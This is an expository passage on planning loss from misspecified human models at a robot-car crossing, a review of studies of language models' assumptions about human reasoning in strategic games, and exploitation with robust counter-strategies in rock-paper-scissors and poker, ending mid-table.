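A planner uses its human model only to choose between plans, so a wrong model does no harm if a correct one would have led to the same plan. Whether an error does harm depends on the payoffs as well as on the people.

### The crossing

A robot car and a human driver reach a narrow crossing at the same moment, and each must immediately choose to cross or wait. Crossing alone earns 10 and waiting earns 0. If both cross, each loses 100. Let w be the probability that the human waits. To the robot, crossing is worth

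10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

This beats the 0 from waiting only if w is above 10/11, or about 91%.

The driver has the same payoffs as the robot. At level 0 she crosses half the time. A level-1 driver expects the robot to cross half the time, which gives her an expected payoff of −45 for crossing, so she waits. A level-2 driver expects the robot to wait, so she crosses. A level-3 driver expects it to cross, so she waits. Nash equilibrium gives the robot little guidance because there are three equilibria: the robot crosses and the human waits, the human crosses and the robot waits, or each waits with probability 10/11.

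If the robot assumes that the driver is at level 1, it crosses. If she is actually at level 2, she crosses too, and the robot loses 100. If the robot instead assumes level 2 and the driver is at level 1, both wait, and the robot misses the 10 it would have gained by crossing.

To compare such errors, write P\*(h | r) for the probability that real people choose h when the robot follows plan r. Let V(r) be the expected reward of plan r, worked out with P\* in place of the human model's prediction. If r̂ is the plan that looks best under the robot's human model, then

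planning loss = maxᵣ V(r) − V(r̂)

Planning loss is the payoff of the best plan against real people minus the payoff of the chosen plan. It is 100 in the collision and 10 in the needless wait. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) defines planning loss the same way for any planner with an inaccurate model of its surroundings, except that it takes the largest loss over all the situations the planner could start from. The loss can't be negative, and it is zero whenever a wrong model leads to the best plan. It counts only the robot's payoffs, so the driver's own loss of 100 in the collision affects it only if the designers have included her losses in those payoffs.

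A model of people can overestimate or underestimate their depth of reasoning or the precision of their choices (how reliable or noisy those choices are). It can also treat a mixed population as a single type, or be wrong about who leads and who follows.

### Too deep or too shallow

The table gives the planning loss for every combination of assumed and true level up to 3, when everyone above level 0 chooses perfectly.

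| Robot assumes | Robot's plan | True level 0 | True level 1 | True level 2 | True level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Level 1 | cross | 45 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Level 2 | wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Level 3 | cross | 45 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A robot that mistakes a level-1 driver for a level-3 driver is wrong by two levels but loses nothing, because drivers at both levels wait. Every one-level error causes some loss, so a larger error isn't always worse. The direction of the error doesn't determine the loss either. The robot loses 100 with a level-2 driver whether it thought she was at level 1 or level 3.

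When each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does, each extra step of reasoning reverses the choice. In the guessing game, each step moves the answer further in the same direction, so against level-1 players, a planner that assumes they are level 3 misses the target by more than one that assumes they are level 2.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same alternation between agents built from a language model. The researchers fixed each agent's depth of reasoning at 0, 1 or 2. Two agents then chose between A and B for 15 rounds, each seeing the other's previous choice, and scored 5 points whenever their choices differed. Every game started with matching choices. A depth-1 agent, which always treats its partner as depth 0, scored the full 75 points with a depth-0 partner and also with a depth-2 partner,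 which it misjudged by two steps. With another depth-1 agent it scored 0, because each expected the other to switch and so kept its own choice in all 15 rounds.

In driving simulations, the two errors can lead to deadlocks and crashes. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) simulates cars at junctions without traffic lights, and *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans’ Latent States* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) simulates a car merging into an occupied lane. In both, level 0 is an aggressive driver who doesn't reason about the others, which makes level-1 drivers cautious and level-2 drivers aggressive. A level-1 car and a level-2 car usually pass each other smoothly. Two level-1 cars can get stuck because both give way, and two level-2 cars can collide because each expects the other to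 yield. Whether these failures happen depends largely on where the cars start. Across 2,000 junction simulations with random starting positions, level-2 cars among other level-2 cars had the lowest success rate of any combination.

### Too reliable or too noisy

Now let the level-1 driver make mistakes according to the logit formula. She prefers waiting to crossing by 45, so

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−45λ))

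This is above 10/11 when 45λ is greater than ln 10, or when λ is above about 0.051. If every payoff were divided by ten, the threshold would be about 0.51.

Suppose the robot correctly assumes that she is level 1 but sets λ to 0.1 when her true λ is 0.04. It predicts that she will wait 98.9% of the time, values crossing at +8.8, and crosses. She actually waits only 86% of the time, so about one crossing in seven ends in a collision, and crossing is worth −5.6. Waiting is worth 0, so the planning loss is 5.6. If the two values of λ are swapped, the robot underestimates how reliably she waits. It therefore waits and gives up the 8.8 that crossing would have earned.

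A robot can lose up to 45 by overestimating a level-1 driver's precision, but at most 10 by underestimating it. The loss of 45 occurs if she is choosing at random. These limits depend on the payoffs, especially the assumption that waiting is safe. That assumption can fail. In one of the junction simulations, a cautious car stopped inside a roundabout to give way, and another car, which had predicted that it would keep moving, ran into it.

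With a level-2 driver, the robot should wait whatever her precision λ is, so its estimate of λ makes no difference. She expects the robot to wait, so she prefers crossing by 10, and noise can raise her probability of waiting to 50% at most.

### One type for a mixed population

Suppose drivers at the crossing have the mix of levels that Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated (32% at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2), and those above level 0 choose perfectly. Half of the level-0 drivers and all of the level-1 drivers then wait, 58% in total, so crossing is worth −36.

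A robot that plans for the most common type of driver assumes level 1 and crosses. Planning for the average level leads to the same choice, because the average is 0.94, which rounds to 1. The robot is right about the typical driver but still loses an average of 36 per encounter. If more than one driver in eleven crosses, waiting is the better plan, no matter how predictable the rest are.

Planning for something between two types can be worse still. The junction study also tested a simple car that gives way to any conflicting car within a set distance, and scored it on collisions, deadlocks and speed. A distance of 6 to 7.5 metres made the car assertive, which worked well when all the other cars were at level 1 but caused many collisions when some or all were at level 2. A distance of 11.5 to 13 metres worked well in every population. Distances in between, from 7.5 to 11 metres, were the worst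 in all three populations. At those distances the car was neither assertive enough nor cautious enough, and could collide with both kinds of driver.

A robot can also mistake a mixture of types for noise. Suppose that 85% of drivers are at level 1 and 15% at level 2, that all of them choose perfectly, and that the robot's human model allows only for level 1 with some value of λ. After enough encounters it settles on λ = 0.039, which reproduces the 85% exactly. It waits, and this is the right plan. It then comes to a more dangerous crossing, where a collision costs each side 1,000. A level-1 driver now prefers waiting by 495, so with λ = 0.039 the robot predicts that practically everyone will wait. It crosses, expecting to earn about 10. The level-2 drivers still cross, because they still expect the robot to wait, and the true value of crossing is

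0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −141.5

The human model was misspecified from the start, but at the first crossing it fitted perfectly and did no harm. Careless people become more careful when the stakes rise, but the level-2 drivers were never careless, and their actions depended on their beliefs about the robot.

### The wrong leader

So far both sides have chosen at the same moment. A robot that uses the leader-follower assumption, with itself as leader, expects the driver to see it commit to crossing and wait, because otherwise they would certainly collide. If she hasn't noticed the robot, or has already committed to crossing herself, they collide and the loss is 100. If the robot makes the opposite mistake and treats a follower as the leader, it waits, and she sees this and crosses. She would have given way if the robot had crossed, so the loss is 10.

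The leader-follower assumption can make the robot overestimate how often the driver will wait, even when she usually does. A follower faces a certain collision if she crosses, so she prefers waiting by 100 and, at λ = 0.04, waits 98% of the time. A level-1 driver has to guess what the robot will do, so she prefers waiting by only 45 and, at the same λ, waits 86% of the time. A robot that has the correct λ but wrongly assumes it is leading therefore expects +8.0 from crossing and gets −5.6 on average.

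Tian and colleagues' results fit this. They tested a planner that always treats the other driver as a follower, running 100 simulated merges for each combination of level and precision. It did reasonably well against level-1 drivers, though its success rate fell as they became noisier, and noticeably worse against level-2 drivers. In one run it began a dangerous merge in front of a level-2 driver because its model predicted that she would yield. Two other planners, which estimated each driver's level and precision as they went, succeeded more than 95% of the time. But these planners also capped collision risk, so their better human model may not account for the whole difference.

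### When a prediction error matters

At the crossing, the robot's plan depends only on whether its prediction of w is above or below 10/11. If the prediction and the true probability are on the same side of 10/11, the planning loss is zero, however far apart they are. If they are on opposite sides, the loss is |110w − 100|, where w is the true probability.

A more accurate model of a person can produce a worse plan. The level-1 driver in the earlier example, with λ = 0.04, waits 86% of the time. A robot that models her as a level-2 driver with perfect precision predicts that she will never wait. Its prediction is off by 86 percentage points, but the robot waits, which is the right plan. A robot that correctly models her as level 1 but sets λ to 0.1 is off by only 13 points, yet it loses 5.6.

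A prediction just on the wrong side of the threshold does little harm, because the two plans are worth almost the same there. If the robot predicts 92% and the truth is 90%, it crosses and loses 1 on average. Small errors do more harm when the stakes are high. Suppose a collision loses the robot 10,000 instead of 100. The threshold rises to 99.9%, and crossing loses about 100 for each percentage point the true probability is below it. If the robot predicts a 100% chance that the driver will wait and the truth is 99%, it calculates a payoff of +10 from crossing but gets about −90 on average.

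*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) separates the size of an error from its effect on decisions, using a task without people. A simulated agent on an 8-by-8 grid must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Its model predicts twelve quantities, but only six of them, such as the agent's position, affect what it should do. Wang and colleagues added noise to the predictions and varied which quantities it affected. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time when the extra noise was on irrelevant quantities and 37% of the time when it was mostly on relevant ones, although the two models' total errors were within 1% of each other. Even noise on the agent's position did no harm when it was too small to change the predicted cell, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell.

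The relevant quantities depend on the task. When the researchers changed the rules so that a previously irrelevant colour showed which of two goals was safe, the success rate with a model that had noise on the colour fell from 97% to 82%. Another model had learned only from random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned what happens when the key is picked up, and the agent never reached the goal. A model of human drivers that has learned from traffic in which nearly everyone gives way could fail in the same way, because its average error could be small even if it is wrong about the few who don't. However, the evidence is strongest for the models with artificial noise. Among the seven that learned from data, neither total error nor error on the relevant quantities reliably predicted success.

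Looking further ahead tends to make a relevant error worse, because each predicted step starts from the one before. In Wang and colleagues' grid, noise on the relevant quantities did more damage in deeper searches, while noise on the irrelevant ones was harmless at any search depth. Jiang and colleagues found that a planner that has estimated its model from little data can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one on which it will be judged. This may partly explain why Swamy and colleagues found some wrong predictions of drivers useful.

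An error also does less harm when several actions are good enough. Mu and colleagues repeated their matching game with three options, two of which would score whatever the other agent chose. The score for pairs of depth-1 agents rose from 0 points to 54. But two agents choosing at random would average 50, and the researchers had also made the language model's output more random, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra option.

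### Measuring the loss after the event

Planning loss is easy to calculate at the crossing because the example specifies how people behave. In real traffic nobody knows P\*, so *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) uses *regret* instead. Regret compares the robot's action with the one that would have been best given the recorded behaviour of the people around it.

They applied this to 96 simulated 20-second driving scenes. The 20 scenes with the highest regret overlapped by only 35% with the 20 in which the car's predictions were furthest from the other cars' actual paths. In one scene with large prediction errors and low regret, the car kept predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes, which didn't affect its own driving. In tests with a real robot and a pedestrian, a wrong prediction that didn't affect the robot's route had a regret of 0.05 on a scale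 from 0 to 1, slightly less than the 0.08 for a correct prediction. A wrong prediction that led to a collision had a regret of 0.31.

The scale runs from 0 to 1 because raw payoffs were hard to compare between scenes. In one simulated scene, the car hit a truck that it had wrongly expected to pull away. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic. The car's reward function gave almost the same regret for the collision (11.4) and the swerve (11.7). Nakamura and colleagues therefore used the logit formula to convert the rewards into probabilities, which gave 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve. Planning loss has the same weakness as raw payoffs, since it is only as sensible as the payoffs the designers chose.

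Regret and planning loss can also disagree, because regret includes bad luck. With the level-1 driver whose λ is 0.04, waiting is the best plan, so it has no planning loss. But the driver waits 86% of the time, and each time the robot could have earned 10 by crossing, so the robot's average regret is 8.6. If it always crossed, its average regret would be 14.2. The difference of 5.6 is the planning loss of crossing, so comparing average regrets identifies the better plan, while the regret from a single encounter may not.

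Nakamura and colleagues' calculation keeps people's recorded actions fixed, which works only if the driver would have done the same thing whatever the robot did. If a robot waits for a driver who would have followed its lead, she crosses. Given that she crossed, waiting was the robot's best choice, so the regret is zero, but the planning loss is 10. A robot could make this mistake at every crossing without it showing up in any recorded encounter.

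## Language models' assumptions about how people reason

The robots at the crossing used a model of people that someone had written as a formula, but a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no such formula to inspect. If it bids in an auction or negotiates for a customer, its choices still depend on some assumption about how people will choose, and researchers have to infer that assumption from its answers. Some ask the model to play against people, some ask it to predict what people will do, and some ask it to answer as if it were one of them. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so the results depend heavily on how the request is worded.

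### Five models in the guessing game

In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues gave the guessing game to five models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They copied 16 scenarios from five earlier experiments with people. The scenarios differed in group size, target and opponents, who ranged from first-year students to people feeling angry. Each model answered each scenario 50 times, in a new conversation each time, and explained its choice.

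For six of the scenarios, Alekseenko and colleagues list the average guess of the people in the original experiment. Four of the models guessed lower than people in all six, while Llama guessed higher in five. The researchers conclude that models other than Llama overestimate their opponents' sophistication. The press release, HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, adds that the models often play "too smart" and lose. (It also names Claude Sonnet 4, a later model than the one in the paper.)

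But the target is a fraction of the average, so a good guess is always below the human average, and a model that guesses below it may be playing well. A model that is trying to win should come as close as it can to the target. If it joins 17 people who average m, and the target is a fraction p of the average of all 18, the number that exactly matches the target is

x = 17pm / (18 − p)

The table compares this winning guess with the models' average guesses in the four scenarios that had 18 players and a known human average.

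| Opponents and target | Human average | Winning guess | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, one half | 27.1 | 13 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 42.1 |
| Nagel's students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19 | 13.5 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 41.8 |
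| Game theory conferences, two thirds | 19.0 | 12 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 37.8 |

Excluding Llama, the headline claim holds for Nagel's students when the target is two thirds of the average, and for the conference audiences. All four models guessed too low in those cases. When the target is one half, their guesses fall on both sides of the winning guess. Against the economics students, three of the four guessed too high, as if the students were less sophisticated than they were. GPT-4o's guess of 23.7 would have been a best response if the others had averaged about 36, but they averaged 29.

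The two groups of students played the same game with the same target. The economics students guessed about seven points lower than the other group, but all five models guessed higher against them. The description of the opponents may explain this. In a two-player scenario with the same kind of students, the prompt said they had no formal training in game theory, which seems like a reason to expect high guesses.

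The averages also don't show how much the answers varied. Gemini's average of 13.4 in the first row is almost exactly the winning guess, but the standard deviation of its answers was 19.5. Guesses can't go below 0, so some must have been far above 13 to produce that spread, and a typical answer may have been nowhere near the target.

Two of the six scenarios had only two players, so the lower number always wins and a guess of 0 wins or ties whatever the opponent does. The four models averaged between 10 and 26 in these scenarios, and Llama averaged about 45. No belief about people makes a higher guess better than 0, so this mistake doesn't show that the models have a wrong belief about people. Most people made the same mistake in the original experiment, where only 10% of the students and 37% of the conference audience chose 0.

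A more serious problem for the headline finding is that the prompt told each model it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge, intelligence and education. A model could treat this as background and try to win, or it could play the part of a group member. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes played the part. In one scenario, the opponents had scored badly on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer. Claude began one explanation by saying that, as someone with a low score, it tended to go with its first instinct. Its average guess against these opponents was 41.9, compared with 6.7 against people with high scores. In that group of 24, with a target of two thirds, 41.9 could match the target only if the others averaged about 64, well above what random guessing would produce. The guess makes little sense as an attempt to win,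 but it is consistent with imitating a careless player.

The experiment can't show whether the models were acting as group members or trying to win. If they were acting as group members, the human average is the right benchmark, and four of the five models portrayed people as reasoning too deeply. If they were trying to win, they erred in both directions. All the models except Llama adjusted sensibly to their opponents, guessing much lower against conference audiences than against students.

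### Too rational is not the same as too deep

Language models can also mispredict people's choices when there is no opponent. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people choose between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. The study defines the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value.

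When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational choice, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the larger Llama 3 model showed the same pattern, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.93. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

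Part of this failure is overconfidence. With step-by-step reasoning, the models gave nearly the same answer each time a question was repeated, so the researchers used one answer per problem. This amounts to predicting that everyone will choose the same gamble, when people's choices are split. For three of the four models tested both ways, the squared error was larger with step-by-step reasoning than without it. In quantal response terms, these models overestimate people's precision. Lowering the precision would still not capture people's systematic departures from expected value, such as taking risks for a small chance of a large gain.

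None of this concerns depth of reasoning, because a gamble has no other player. A model could make this error and still be right about how many steps of reasoning people take in a game, or avoid the error and be wrong about the steps. The distinction matters for planning because, at the crossing, overestimating a level-1 driver's precision could send the robot into a collision, but overestimating her depth by two levels did no harm.

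Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite kind of inference, from a person's choice to what that person likes. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those that people made from the same 47 observations. Both people and the model seem to interpret people's choices as more rational than they are. A designer who judges a model's predictions by whether they look plausible is therefore likely to miss the error. This tendency may not extend to games, where Zhu and colleagues estimated that people attribute much less precision to other players than they themselves show.

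### Models that play too shallowly

In Arad and Rubinstein's money request game, one of the same models produced almost the opposite of the headline result. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, had GPT-4o play the game 1,000 times without special instructions. It asked for 19 shekels, the level-1 request, 87% of the time. Only 12% of Arad and Rubinstein's students asked for 19, while 62% went one or two steps further. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that Manning and Horton mention, found the same preference for 19 in several models. Varied prompts, demographic descriptions and further training did not eliminate the preference.

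The shallow assumption has a price. Among those students, 6% asked for 20 and 30% asked for 18, so the average earnings from asking for 19 and for 17 are

19 + 0.06 × 20 = 20.2 shekels

17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23.0 shekels

A request of 17 does at least as well as any other, so asking for 19 gives a planning loss of 2.8 shekels. GPT-4o guesses too low against Nagel's students when the target is two thirds of the average, guesses too high against economics students, and stops too early in the money request game. These errors are hard to describe as one mistaken belief about how deeply people reason.

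Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, tried to measure depth across a wider range of games. Six models from 2024 played 15 two-player games against each other, for 30 rounds each, and answered with only a number. The researchers then fitted the Poisson cognitive hierarchy to the choices. The average number of steps ranged from 0.44 for Qwen-max to 1.25 for GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.22. Using the same kind of model, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated an average of between 0.70 and 0.76 for people. By this measure, some language models reason less deeply than people, some reason more deeply, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B reason about as deeply. The comparison is rough, because the games were different and this kind of model counts careless choices as a lack of depth.

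These levels depended heavily on the prompt. When the models could see the earlier rounds, all six estimates rose, and Qwen-max went from 0.44 to 1.23. This rise may not come from deeper reasoning, since a player who merely adjusts to past results can look as if she is reasoning through more steps, as Nagel's later rounds showed. When each model first discussed the game with a second copy of itself acting as an adviser, five of the six estimates fell. *CHBench* also reports that a model's level hardly changed from one opponent to another. This is expected in the basic version, where the prompt gave no information about the opponent or its past moves.

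Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models have a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game, which they recall from training and do not revise during play. The evidence comes from Qwen 2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models tended to guess lower in the guessing game, but there were exceptions. The 32-billion model answered 44.4 at every setting for output randomness. That is the second number in the sequence that starts from the top of the range (67, 44, 30), so the model may have been eliminating numbers instead of climbing levels from 50. The 3-billion model averaged about 1, 45 or 39, depending only on how many bits were used to store each parameter. Someone who saw only the guess of 1 might mistake it for very deep reasoning.

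Teo's evidence that the models don't revise their play comes from a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the average contributions of Qwen models of every size rose slightly. The 32-billion-parameter model did not cut its contribution even in a round that the prompt identified as the last, with one exception that Teo treats as noise.

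This is reasonable evidence that these models don't imitate how people change over a game, but only weak evidence that they reason to a fixed depth. A player who cares only about her own tokens should contribute nothing, whatever she expects the others to do, so contributions measure willingness to cooperate more than the number of steps of reasoning. The groups also consisted of copies of the same model, so a player who matched the others would have had little reason to cut back. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model the others' average contribution, it responded about as strongly as people who cooperate conditionally. Teo also points out that larger models in another benchmark do stop cooperating in the last round.

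In an earlier paper, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo compares models with people using studies published since 2022. Teo describes models as fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, and calls the direction of these differences strikingly consistent. But the differences don't all go in the same direction. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, so the equilibrium is for both to betray. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was further from equilibrium. Teo attributes the differences to models recalling textbook solutions to famous games instead of working them out. That fits the answers in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the levels of the guessing game (50, 33, 22, 15) and mentioned what studies had found. It fits GPT-3.5's cooperation less well, since the textbook solution to the prisoner's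 dilemma is to betray.

### Newer models

A model tested on a famous game may recall the answer instead of working it out. Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar therefore designed or adapted four games for *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, in which nearly every depth of reasoning up to 10 leads to a different action. In one game, five players sit in a ring and the correct number goes 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on as the depth increases, so a model can't succeed by repeatedly subtracting the same amount. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

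When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, mainly because it stopped one step short against deeper opponents. The individual steps were nearly always correct. These models can evidently reason to depths that very few people reach, so a limited ability to reason deeply probably doesn't explain how they play against people.

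The models had much more difficulty inferring the opponent's depth. In a second set of trials, they saw 30 of the opponent's past actions and no description. Even with fairly reliable opponents, accuracy was 81% or more in the modified money request game, between 55% and 66% in the ring, and under 3% in a game where two players each demand a share of a fixed sum. Accuracy was lower still with noisier opponents. Models did better in the trials where their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 40% accurate in those trials and 19% accurate in the others, but it reasoned this way only 6% of the time.

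The models also chose the wrong action against level-0 opponents, even though their written reasoning correctly predicted what such an opponent would do. The task required only one best response to that prediction, but the models reasoned for several more steps and chose an action that was far too deep. This error could matter with real people, since Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate that about a third of them are at level 0. But Zhang and Sarkar simulated their opponents with the level-k formula, so the experiment doesn't test how well the models would infer a real person's depth of reasoning.

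Other recent studies compare newer models with people, though mostly in how they play. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses an inspection game, in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. In the formula that best described people's choices, a player considers how her moves will influence her opponent's next ones. The same formula best described the choices of GPT-5, which was not prompted to reason that way. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) covers four models, including GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. In coordination games, GPT-OSS succeeded in 44% to 56% of pairings, about as often as people (47% to 53%), while the other three models succeeded in 17% to 33%.

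The resemblance does not hold for every new model or every game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with models including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and versions of GPT-5.6 in a simulated race to develop AI, where each player repeatedly chooses between a safe and an unsafe action. The leading models tended towards extreme policies, and people varied more. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose unsafe choices were predicted by the same features of the game, in the same order of importance, as people's. The most important feature was the opponent's previous action. Playing like a person is indirect evidence of knowing how people play, because a player can predict others without playing like them.

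### Giving the model a population

The simplest fix is to change the prompt. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* reports that models did better in the inspection game when prompted to predict the opponent's choice before making their own. Another option is to train a model on human data. Liu and colleagues mention that other researchers trained a language model on the gamble choices, and that it then predicted those choices about as well as specialised machine-learning models did.

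Neither of these directly addresses the differences between people. Fifty answers from one model usually cluster around a single choice, and making its output more random widens the cluster without producing the separate groups that appear in human data. Teo recovered most of the human spread in the public goods game by pooling models of different sizes and settings. Manning and Horton built a population from copies of GPT-4o by deliberately giving them different levels of reasoning.

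They wrote ten prompts, including one for a level-0 thinker who takes the most guaranteed money and one for someone who varies between levels 1, 2 and 3. They then looked for the mixture of prompts whose requests best matched those of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students. In the best mixture, 47% of the copies varied between levels 1 and 3, 34% varied between levels 0 and 5, 11% picked low numbers at random, and most of the rest were at level 0.

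A good match to one game proves little, as the fits of quantal response to single games showed. Manning and Horton made the same point with deliberately silly alternatives. A set of copies that each always picked one fixed number matched the students' choices perfectly but failed to predict choices in two variants of the game that Arad and Rubinstein had also run. The population of reasoning levels predicted both variants much better than unprompted GPT-4o did. In four new games that 955 people played online, its prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than that of unprompted GPT-4o, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares match the real ones. In two of the four, it predicted people's choices more accurately than the original students' choices in the corresponding game did.

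For a harder test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 games by varying the rules and drew 1,500 at random. In one possible game, players choose a number from 5 to 14, receive two points fewer than their number, and each get 10 extra points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. After exclusions, 4,249 people had each played one game, or about three people per game. Manning and Horton had settled the mixture months earlier and did not adjust it. They scored each forecast by the probability it had assigned to the numbers people chose.

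| Forecast | Probability that the prompted population gave to people's choices, relative to this forecast |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Every number equally likely | 1.22 times |

The prompted population beat every alternative, in games that GPT-4o is very unlikely to have seen in training. But it beat a forecast that uses no information about people (the last row) by only 22%, and that forecast beat the other three. The scoring partly explains this, because it heavily penalises forecasts that are confident and wrong. Manning and Horton made most of the forecasts, including their own, less confident by mixing in 20% random choice. Even so, people chose the population's most likely number only 24% of the time.

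The cognitive hierarchy could probably have done better as well. Manning and Horton used the average depth that Camerer and colleagues suggest and assumed that people above level 0 make no mistakes. Wright and Leyton-Brown's recommended version has a lower average depth and allows mistakes at every level, which would make its forecasts less confident. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a prompted population is better than the best behavioural formula. The prompted population's clearer advantage is that it needs only a verbal description of the game, whereas someone has to work out the payoffs and a suitable level 0 before using a formula.

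A planner could use such a population as its human model and calculate its own best response with ordinary arithmetic. The language model would then not have to decide how many steps of reasoning to take, which Zhang and Sarkar's models got wrong against level-0 opponents. The forecast would still cover only people's first attempt at an unfamiliar game, and Manning and Horton have tested it only with GPT-4o.

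## Exploiting people's predicted mistakes, and being exploited in return

A planner whose human model predicts people's mistakes can exploit them. *Exploitation* here means earning more than the equilibrium payoff by best responding to mistakes that the model predicts. It differs from deception, which is causing someone to believe something false. A player who chooses paper because her opponent favours rock is exploiting him without deceiving him. Deception can also occur when both players are playing an equilibrium, as when a poker player bluffs. Exploitation also differs from ordinary adaptation. A visitor to Britain who drives on the left is best responding to the other drivers, but they aren't making a mistake.

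The definition is clearest in two-player *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of these games, so there is only one payoff to beat. But at the crossing, the robot earns 10 in one equilibrium and 0 in the other two.

### Betting on rock

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the winner of each round takes 1 from the loser and a tie pays nothing. In equilibrium both players choose at random and earn 0 on average. Now suppose a program predicts that its opponent will play rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each. If the prediction is right, always playing paper earns

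0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 a round

An opponent who expects the program to always play paper will play scissors every time, and the program will lose 1 a round. If the only other possibility is that the opponent plays as predicted, always playing paper comes out ahead on average only when the program is more than 80% sure of its prediction.

The program can hedge by playing paper with probability q and choosing at random otherwise. It then earns 0.25q if the prediction is right and loses at most q if it is wrong. Lowering q reduces both figures in proportion, so the largest possible loss is always four times the possible gain.

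Rock is a better hedge than random play. It beats scissors, which an opponent who anticipates paper will play, and it breaks even against the predicted opponent, just as random play does.

| Program's strategy | Average gain if the prediction is right | Largest average loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always random | 0 | 0 |
| Paper a third of the time, otherwise random | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.167 | 0.333 |
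| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

Compared with always playing paper, the mixture of paper and rock reduces the gain by a third and the possible loss by two thirds.

In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022), people played rock-paper-scissors against several computer opponents and learned to exploit the predictable ones. Against opponents with no such weakness, their own play was close to random, so a program that expected them to favor rock would gain little.

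### Robust counter-strategies in poker

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, studied the same trade-off in two-player Texas Hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes. They define a strategy's *exploitability* as how far its payoff can fall below the equilibrium payoff in the worst case. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper has an exploitability of 1.

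They first computed approximate best responses to seven poker programs. For each one, they typically recorded five million hands, counted how often the program took each action in each type of situation, and worked out the best reply to those frequencies. Each reply beat the program it was designed for, sometimes by a huge margin, but usually lost to the other programs.

Johanson and colleagues' solution was to imagine an opponent who follows the model with probability p on each hand and otherwise does whatever hurts the AI most. The equilibrium strategy against this imaginary opponent is called a *restricted Nash response*. They proved that no strategy with equal or lower exploitability earns more against the model.

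In the rock-paper-scissors example, the restricted Nash response is random play when p is below two thirds, because the opponent's free choices can then cancel out the extra rocks. When p is between two thirds and eight ninths, the response is the mixture of paper and rock in the table. When p is above eight ninths, it is playing paper every time.

The poker results show the same pattern. The table gives the winnings of three strategies in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. A60 is a weak program from the researchers' earlier, failed attempt to exploit opponents.

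| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
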